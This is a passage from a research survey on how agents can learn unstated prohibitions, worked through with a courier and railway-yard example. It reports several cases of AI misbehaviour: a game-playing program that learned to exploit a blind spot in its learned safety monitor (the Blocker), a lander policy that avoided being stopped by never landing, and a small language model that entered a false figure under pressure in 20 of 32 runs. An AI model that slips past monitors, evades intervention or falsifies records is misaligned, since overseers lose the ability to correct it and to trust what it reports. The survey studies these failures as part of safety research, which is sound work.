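In another test, a running robot was penalised for going beyond position 8. The program located this limit with a mean squared error of 0.073, compared with 69.74 for an earlier method. An error of 69.74 means placing the limit about 8.4 units from its true position, near the robot's starting point. The new program had an advantage in this comparison because half of its 200 demonstrations were labelled violations, while the earlier method received none.

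Ranking whole demonstrations doesn't show which moment was wrong. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, split an agent's behaviour into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything in it is unsafe. The program estimates a state's probability of being safe as the share of its appearances that are in safe segments. Suppose a safe street corner beside a forbidden yard appears in 10 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones. Its estimated probability of being safe is 25%, so the program forbids the corner along with the yard. With enough feedback, the program may still forbid safe states, but it won't permit unsafe ones. Shorter segments reduce these errors but require more labels from the evaluator.

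In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, this method came within about 80% of the performance of a method given the true safety costs. It asked only about behaviour that included enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison this took about 1,950 questions on average, and the method did better than others that could ask 2,000 questions chosen in other ways. A four-legged robot trained with costs learned from a much simpler robot was also about as safe as one trained with the true costs. Here too, the evaluator was a program that had access to the right answers.

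A crowd can reveal a rule that one person's preferences leave ambiguous. If a courier prefers the street to the yard, the reason may be time. If people who would save time by crossing the yard reject it too, time can't explain the pattern. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, formalise this by giving everyone the same penalty $K$ for an unsafe act and allowing their other goals to differ. For behaviour lasting $L$ steps, everyone ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one if

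$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $r_{\text{user}}$ is the reward a person assigns to a step for reasons other than safety. With 20 steps worth at most 1 each, two sequences can differ by at most 40 in personal reward, so a penalty above 40 always decides the matter. A single reward function learned from unlimited comparisons will then also rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

This reward function also reflects the crowd's personal goals, and if one group supplies most of the data, it may favour that group's goals. Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of behaviours that different people would prefer, and train the agent to combine them for a new task. The table gives averages over six simulated robot tasks.

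| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the new task and ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adds the crowd's learned reward to the task reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combines preferred behaviours (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Knows the true safety costs | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the preferences, the safety cost rose but the task reward hardly changed, so mistaken answers mainly damaged what the agent had learned about the prohibition.

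### Someone has to think of the situation

The data in all three studies included unsafe behaviour, some of it from agents trained to ignore safety. If no recording had shown anyone crossing the yard, nobody could have ranked or labelled a crossing. More generally, someone has to think of a situation before asking about it, and it is easy to overlook a prohibition that has never mattered.

ReQueST shifts this difficulty to the generative model, which has to produce the situations that the learner asks about. In the test with the trap, the program could place the robot anywhere in the square, so it would eventually find the trap. In another test, the learner had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9. It could ask about the missing digits because Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten. A generator trained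 only on the courier's deliveries might never produce a picture of the yard.

Choosing which question to ask is easier if the yard is already on the list of possible questions. If answers are right 95% of the time, a question about a place with a 50% chance of being forbidden provides 0.49 nats of information on average, while a question about a place with a 1% chance provides only 0.03. But uncertainty is a poor guide to importance. If the firm is equally unsure about the yard and the towpath, it should ask about the yard first, because a mistake there could kill someone, while a mistake about the towpath wastes a few minutes.

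A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of rules the learner considers possible, so identifying the right one among $M$ rules takes at least $\log_2 M$ questions, even if every answer is correct.

| What the rule might be | Possible rules | Fewest questions that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A whole-number speed limit from 30 to 130 km/h | 101 | 7 |
| A ban on places with one of 1,000 known features | 1,000 | 10 |
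| A ban on any combination of 25 squares | 33.6 million | 25 |
| A ban on any combination of 1,000 squares | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 |
| A ban on any combination of ten-step routes, with eight directions per step | $2^{8^{10}}$ | 1.07 billion |

The second row assumes that the firm can describe situations with any mixture of features. If 5% of answers were wrong, the minimum number of questions would rise by about 40%. Demonstrations can reduce the number needed. In the 25-square town of Chou and colleagues, four demonstrations left three possible maps, in which one or both of two squares were forbidden. Asking about one of those squares, and then about the other if the first was forbidden, would identify the correct map.

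Asking random questions is impractical in a large space of situations. If 10 of a million situations involve an unknown prohibition, a learner that picks situations at random will need about 91,000 questions on average to reach one. A person who knows about railways would suggest the yard almost at once, and a language model might too.

Language models can help with interviews. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models question people about what they wanted in tasks such as recommending articles. Participants reported that the questions brought up considerations they had not anticipated. A model can also work from a template. Each scenario in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) contains a moral norm, a pressure that rewards breaking it, and a short list of options, often including one to wait or ask for help. A good question about the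 yard needs the same three parts. But these scenarios start from known kinds of norms and pressures, so they don't show how often a model would find a prohibition that nobody had listed. To measure that, researchers could hide several slack rules in a simulated town, give a model the map and the deliveries, and count how many of the rules its first 20 questions uncover.

The model should not also answer the questions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. When "executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops" was changed to "laid off" the squad, people's average rating rose from −2.49 to 0.04, but a model's rose only from −4 to −3.61. A model that misses such differences could wrongly predict what a courier would say about the unusual cases that the firm most needs to ask about.

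### What people say and what they do

A courier who says "I would never go in there" may still go in when it is raining and there are six parcels left to deliver. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether answers to moral dilemmas predict behaviour. One group had to decide whether to give a mouse an electric shock to spare five others, without knowing that the shock was fake. Another group only imagined the dilemma, and they were twice as likely to refuse to give the shock. In the group that faced the decision, people's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

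Much of the research on moral judgement doesn't ask participants about their own conduct. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), for example, deliberately asks people to evaluate what others did, and describes this as a study of judgement rather than decision-making. The difference also matters for language models. *Principled Under Pressure* presents the same facts to a model both as a story about someone else and as a situation the model is in. In one scenario, a release coordinator called Dana is under pressure to enter a false figure. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged the honest entry to be right, but when put in Dana's place it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs.

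How much this gap matters depends on what the firm wants to do. To predict when the courier will trespass, it should rely on conduct where it can. To teach a robot the rule, it may do better to rely on the stated answer, since a courier who cuts through the yard when late but admits that it's wrong has described the prohibition correctly. Choosing the answer over the conduct is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, because the data don't establish which of the two represents the courier's values.

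Biased answers are also informative, provided the bias is known. Suppose couriers like to sound scrupulous, so half of those who are free to use the yard say it is forbidden, while 95% of those under a ban say so. The answer "forbidden" then provides only 0.64 nats of evidence for a ban, but that is about as much as 1,900 ordinary trips provide. The answer "allowed" still provides 2.3 nats of evidence against a ban, compared with 2.9 without the bias, because few couriers under a ban would give it.

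The firm could estimate such a bias by asking about situations that the courier does face. If the courier says that the garden is out of bounds and walks round it every day, the answer and the conduct agree. But this tests the courier's honesty only about prohibitions that constrain the route. The courier has practised keeping out of the garden and knows how inconvenient that is, but may be guessing about the yard, having never been tempted by it.

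## Violations, corrections, punishments and written rules as evidence

The courier may only be guessing about the yard, but the ban may have left evidence elsewhere. A manager may have reported a trespasser or called a robot back from the yard gate, someone may have paid a fine, the grass beside the tracks may be untrodden, or the gate may have a sign. Any of these can reveal a prohibition that doesn't affect the courier's route, but most of them exist only if somebody broke the rule or had a reason to break it.

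### One labelled violation

A negative example is a behaviour shown to the learner and labelled as wrong. Suppose the delivery firm gives its robot a recording of someone walking through the yard, labelled "forbidden". If the label is reliable, this one recording rules out every hypothesis under which walking through the yard is allowed, which no number of deliveries by a faultless courier could do.

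The label doesn't show why the walk was wrong. Suppose a place can be private, on railway land, unpaved, or any combination of these. The rule forbids every place that has at least one of the features on a certain list, and there are eight possible lists. The yard has all three features, the garden is private and unpaved, and the towpath is only unpaved.

| Features on the list | Garden | Yard | Towpath |
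|---|---|---|---|
| None | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Private | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Railway | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Unpaved | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Private, railway | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Private, unpaved | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Railway, unpaved | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| All three | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

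The labelled violation rules out only the empty list. Four of the other seven lists forbid the towpath, so a learner that started with all eight equally likely now gives a towpath ban a probability of 57%, up from 50%. If the learner is also given the garden ban, it can rule out the list that contains only "railway", and the probability rises to 67%. The towpath is legal, so the evidence about the yard and the garden has made the learner's estimate less accurate.

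One permitted trip along the towpath would correct this, because it would rule out every list that includes "unpaved". Two lists would remain, "private" and "private, railway", which give different results only for railway land that is open to the public, such as a station forecourt. With rules of this form, a permitted example shows that none of a place's features is prohibited, while a violation shows only that at least one of them is. A violation is therefore most useful alongside a permitted example that differs from it in a single feature.

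As with rankings of whole demonstrations, the learner may have to work out which part of a recording was wrong. Low and Kumar (2025) study this problem in *TRACES* for learners that receive only sparse safety feedback and no definition of safety.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson adapted IRL to use failed demonstrations. The method they started from finds a policy whose average features, such as the minutes spent on each kind of ground, match those of the successful demonstrations. They added the term

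$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the gap between the policy and the failed demonstrations on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is a weight. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this term favours policies that are far from the failures, and the program concentrates on fitting the successes first. In tests on simulated and real robots, it learned faster and generalised better than the original method, especially with few successful demonstrations.

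*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that the method needs someone to label the failures and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the programmer left railway land off the list of features, the robot could attribute the yard violation only to the ground being private or unpaved.

The label marking a demonstration as a violation is essential, because without it a single walk through the yard would rule out a yard ban in Scobee and Sastry's model. Some methods tolerate a few unlabelled bad demonstrations, but they need a majority of good ones to identify the bad ones.

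Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, argue that most IRL methods lack information about places with low reward, and they use negative demonstrations to supply it. Such demonstrations are easy to get when the failure is dropping a parcel, which beginners do by accident, but nobody should do something as dangerous as walking on a railway to provide one. Engineers can instead create artificial examples of a violation, as Waymo's researchers did with collisions, but only if they already know that it is a violation.

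### Stopping the learner in time

A supervisor can also label a violation just before it happens, by stopping the learner. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* with programs learning to play three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the program chose a move that the researchers had defined as catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the supervision.

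In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Programs without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised programs caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner supervision cut the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. The Pong Blocker also worked on other programs, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

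In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level and score more points there. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the program learned to die this way by waiting in the top right corner of the screen. That corner looked unlike the other positions, which apparently caused the Blocker to err. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

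They also tested programs that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. None of these programs stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, the likely reason was forgetting. Once a program had mastered the game, it rarely tried the forbidden move and so was rarely penalized, and its probability of making the move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A learner can thus forget a prohibition after it has learned to behave well, because it is rarely penalized anymore.

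The main cost of this approach is the supervisor's time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempts the Blocker has to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours. But the program attempted catastrophes often only because it had just begun to learn. For a program that already avoided the forbidden zone, $\rho$ would be about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

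A robot that copies the courier resembles the experienced program. If it tries to enter an open yard once in 3,000 trips, a supervisor would have to watch 360,000 trips, or 1,500 years of deliveries, to stop it 120 times. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on. Here, that would mean giving the robot errands that make it more likely to cross the yard.

The supervisor doesn't have to wait until the last moment. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability that a supervisor stops a learner in state $s$ as

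$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi) = 1-\exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\right).$$

The function $c$ measures the danger of each step under the learner's policy $\pi$. The supervisor is more cautious when $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are larger. Suppose entering the yard has a danger of 3, every other step has none, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.8. If a robot is certain to enter the yard, the supervisor stops it with probability 28% when it is ten steps away, 63% at five steps and 91% at one. If $\gamma$ is 0.97 instead, the probability at ten steps rises to 89%.

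The learner can therefore discover a prohibition without breaking it, but only if it is on course to break it. When a robot walks down the street to the usual customer, the yard adds no danger to the sum, and the probability of a stop is zero whether or not the yard is forbidden.

Poletti and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback from a simulated teacher, the robot earned about five times as much reward as the best robot trained without feedback. They also showed 100 volunteers a series of videos of a robot and asked when they would stop it. In three of the four episodes for which they report times, the formula came close to the volunteers' typical choice.

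When a supervisor stops a learner, the learner finds out what to avoid but not what to do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that only the best policy avoids being stopped if the supervisor stops every departure from it, but a great many policies do, some of them useless, if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. In their example, a supervisor prevents a simulated lunar lander from descending too fast near the ground. A program that learns only to avoid being stopped then stays away from the ground and never lands.

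Their remedy is to keep the learner close to an earlier policy, such as one trained by imitation. With this constraint, the lander learned to land. In the courier's case, it would stop a robot from hiding in the depot to avoid its supervisor. But an earlier policy learned from the courier's deliveries contains no information about the yard either.

Some harms also leave the supervisor no time to act. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, notes that the method of Saunders and colleagues covers only immediate harms that blocking a single action can prevent. If a robot is riding a bicycle with bad brakes, the supervisor has to intervene at the top of a steep lane, before anything looks wrong.

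Supervision is tiring, so researchers are trying to automate more of it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to return control. The program and the robot learn together, and a human can take over if needed. But an automatic supervisor can fail in situations unlike those it learned from, as the Road Runner Blocker did, and a rule that has never mattered before is likely to first matter in such a situation.

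### When someone else pays the fine

A learner can discover a prohibition without violating it or being corrected, by watching others be punished. In 2013, Savarimuthu and colleagues studied how an agent in a simulated society could identify norms from the punishments it observes. The basic method is to compare what people did when they were punished with what they did when they weren't. If a newcomer sees ten couriers fined after crossing the garden and nobody fined for whistling in the street, crossing the garden is the more likely cause of the fines, even if several of the ten were whistling at the time.

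Unpunished acts are informative too, though only weakly where enforcement is lax. If one violation in four leads to a fine, a single unpunished walk through the yard multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.75, and ten such walks multiply them by 0.06. A learner could also find out this way that the towpath is legal, provided somebody uses it.

Observed punishments reveal slack prohibitions only if someone breaks them. Suppose the firm has 200 couriers, ten of whom ignore every ban, and one violation in four leads to a fine. With $\beta$ at 1 per minute, the ten cross the garden on 88% of their 2,400 trips a year, which produces about 530 fines. The yard is so slow that they enter it only about once in 25,000 trips, so the firm issues a fine for it about once every 42 years. If all 200 couriers obeyed the rules, there would be no fines for either place, and a newcomer could not tell from the fines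 whether everyone was obeying a rule or no rule existed.

Punishments also need interpretation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices, cites experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner for doing better or worse than they expected. A trainer who expected a robot to cross the garden five times may praise it for crossing only twice. A program that took the praise literally would learn that crossing the garden twice is good.

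### Unbroken vases and untrodden grass

Obeying a prohibition can leave physical evidence that remains afterwards. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice move, but the vase is intact in a room she has been using, and she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about vases.

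Their program considers everything that Alice might have done before the robot arrived. For each possible set of reward weights $\theta$, it calculates the probability of the state $s_0$ that the robot finds:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past},\,s_0\mid\theta).$$

It then chooses the weights that best explain $s_0$, given a prior over them. In a small simulated room, it inferred a penalty for broken vases, and the robot walked round the vase.

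The formula for a route missing from the demonstrations also gives the strength of such evidence. Suppose someone indifferent to vases would break this one on 1% of walks through the room. If it is still intact after 1,000 walks, that is 10 nats of evidence that people took care. A vase in a far corner, which an indifferent person would break once in 100,000 walks, provides only 0.01 nats after the same 1,000 walks.

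Shah and colleagues tested this weakness by putting the vase far from Alice's route but on the robot's. The program inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase, and the robot broke it. They conclude that the method "cannot identify side effects that Alice would never have triggered". When they changed the program's assumptions so that Alice might have started anywhere in the room, its calculation included routes where the vase would have been in her way, and the robot avoided the vase.

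This repair gives the right answer but assumes evidence that may not exist. If Alice really started from the same corner every day, the intact vase is no evidence of her wishes. Overestimating how long she had been in the room causes the same problem. When the program did this, it still learned what to avoid, because the vase's survival is stronger evidence over a longer period, but it got worse at inferring which tasks she wanted done.

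Two simpler programs protected the distant vase without inferring anything about Alice. One penalised any change to the room, and the other penalised making states harder to reach. But in another test, where the robot had to use up a battery to keep a toy train running, both programs failed when the robot's instructions did not include the train. Both avoid welcome changes as well as forbidden ones, like a learner that permits only what someone has demonstrated.

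A physical trace can reveal a prohibition that no recorded demonstrator came near violating, because it reflects the behaviour of everyone who passed by. If hundreds of people live on either side of the railway yard and would save ten minutes by walking across, grass with no path worn through it suggests that something keeps them out. The unworn grass is evidence only if people had a reason to cross, crossing would have left a mark, and nobody has repaired the damage. A gravel yard would look the same whether or not people crossed it. If the grass is behind a high fence, its condition may show only that the fence keeps people out.

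The method also requires a model of how the world changes by itself and knowledge of which features matter, and the original version worked only in small grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots by learning the features and simulating human actions backwards. The resulting program could reproduce a specific skill from a single state. This setting is harder, but the aim is different, because a skill shapes the state that the robot observes, while a slack prohibition may leave no sign in it.

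### Inferring rules as sentences

Some researchers think the problem begins with representing rules as numbers. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that standard IRL can't represent some norms at all. In their example, a care robot should help a patient if, and only if, the patient's latest signal gave consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the latest signal. The reward functions in standard IRL depend on the current state and action, and the state in this example doesn't include earlier signals.

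Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express the first half of this norm as

$$G\big(\text{consent given} \to ((X\ \text{care given})\ U\ \text{consent withdrawn})\big).$$

$G$ means "at all times from now on", $X$ means "at the next step" and $U$ means "until". The other half forbids care from the moment the patient withdraws consent until the patient gives it again. In 500 simulated trials, a standard IRL program learned from 30 demonstrations that followed the norm. In every trial, it did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

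A defender of IRL could reply that the programmer only needs to add the patient's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that programmers can't know what to add until they know the norm, and that storing the robot's entire history would make learning impossible. They concede that a program could learn what to remember along with the reward. They did not show their own method recovering the consent norm from behaviour. They say only that it could do so in principle and that it would take a long time.

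The argument concerns memory, so it doesn't apply to a simple ban on the yard. It would apply if couriers could enter the yard after phoning the signal box. But a more expressive language doesn't add evidence, and their method, called norm inference, still has to choose among rules by looking at behaviour. It prefers short rules $\varphi$ with a low value of

$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\text{demonstrator}) - \text{Viol}_\varphi(\text{random}),$$

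where Viol measures how badly each kind of behaviour breaks the rule. A good rule is thus one that demonstrators keep and that a random walker would often break.

Because of this comparison, norm inference accepts slack prohibitions much more readily than constraint inference does. A random walker would often enter the yard, so "never enter the yard" scores well. Unfortunately, "never use the towpath" also scores well. The method does not account for the courier's wish to save time, which explains why the courier went to neither place.

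Scheutz and Little go further in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If all demonstrators take the same action in a given state, their program treats it as obligatory. If demonstrators take different actions, it treats each of those as permitted. It treats every other action as forbidden unless someone gives it evidence to the contrary. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that this may not match the real norms, since demonstrators may have avoided an action only because it was inefficient.

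They tested the program in a simulated supermarket with rules against shoplifting, taking other people's trolleys and bumping into things. From 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 places where it had to choose. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no rules. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 rounds to do well and broke rules during training.

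The program can also look for changes that all the demonstrations share. It inferred from two shopping trips that shoppers must take a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Paying is a real norm, but putting food in the basket is the purpose of the trip. The program has no rule against theft, though it never steals a trolley, because it avoids every action missing from the demonstrations. Scheutz and Little point out that if the program ended up by chance somewhere no demonstrator had been, it would not have learned how to get out.

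*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines logical rules with constraint inference. The system runs the usual loop, but each action that its policy prefers and the experts never took becomes the seed of a rule. A second program generalises the seed into a readable rule, and the system penalises whatever the rule covers. In a traffic simulation, it learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light.

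The yard supplies no seed, because a policy optimized to save time never prefers it. A rule derived from another seed can still cover the yard, as a rule about private land learned from the garden would. Similarly, "Stay on the road" covers every field in the simulation, including those no driver would have wanted to cross. Because these rules are in words, an engineer can see what they cover and reject any that are too broad.

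The rules in Symplex also allow exceptions. When new expert journeys included a pothole, the system learned to avoid it by briefly leaving the road, despite the penalty. This is sensible for a pothole, but it means the rules strongly discourage actions rather than prohibit them. The evidence so far is a single case study without performance figures.

### Being told the rule

The simplest way to convey a slack prohibition is to state it. A sign that reads "Couriers must not enter railway land" forbids entering the yard, even though no courier has ever had a reason to, and leaves the towpath open. It also covers embankments, tunnels and sidings that nobody has thought to ask the courier about.

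A learner given a written rule still has to work out what its words refer to. Scheutz and Little point out that "do not steal" doesn't specify which movements of a robot's arm count as stealing. In their supermarket, programmers had already solved this problem by writing a monitor for each norm, such as one that detects a player taking a trolley from another. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that norm inference similarly depends on someone supplying propositions that describe the morally relevant facts.

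Written rules are harder to interpret in new cases. The sign on the gate doesn't make clear whether "railway land" includes a station forecourt, a footbridge over the tracks or an old line that is now a cycle path, or whether a drone "enters" the yard by flying over it. Knowing the rule's purpose would settle most of these questions, but it isn't on the sign. Demonstrations can help interpret the rule even though they could not have revealed it. If couriers who obey the sign use the footbridge every day, the rule presumably doesn't cover footbridges.

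Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee obedience either, as shown by the language models that broke stated norms. Written rules also leave out much that people take for granted, such as not breaking a friend's plates while making toast.

| Signal | What it needs | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled violation | Someone to record or invent the violation and label it | Behaviour that is wrong | The feature that made it wrong, and violations that nobody thought to include |
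| Supervisor's stop | A learner on its way to a violation and a supervisor who is watching | Danger on the learner's present course | Rules that the learner has no reason to break, and harms that come too fast or too late to stop |
| Punishment of others | Someone who breaks the rule and gets caught | Acts that people punish | Rules that everyone obeys |
| Trace in the world | People with a reason to break the rule, and a violation that would leave a lasting mark | Things that people avoided, even if nobody saw them do it | Violations that leave no mark, and places where nobody had a reason to go |
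| Rule inferred as a sentence | Demonstrations and a suitable vocabulary | Rules that an engineer can read, including some that depend on the past | Whether people avoid an act because of a rule or because it is no use to them |
| Written rule | An author who thought of the rule and a reader who can interpret it | Prohibitions that have never changed anyone's behaviour | Unwritten rules, and cases that the words don't settle |
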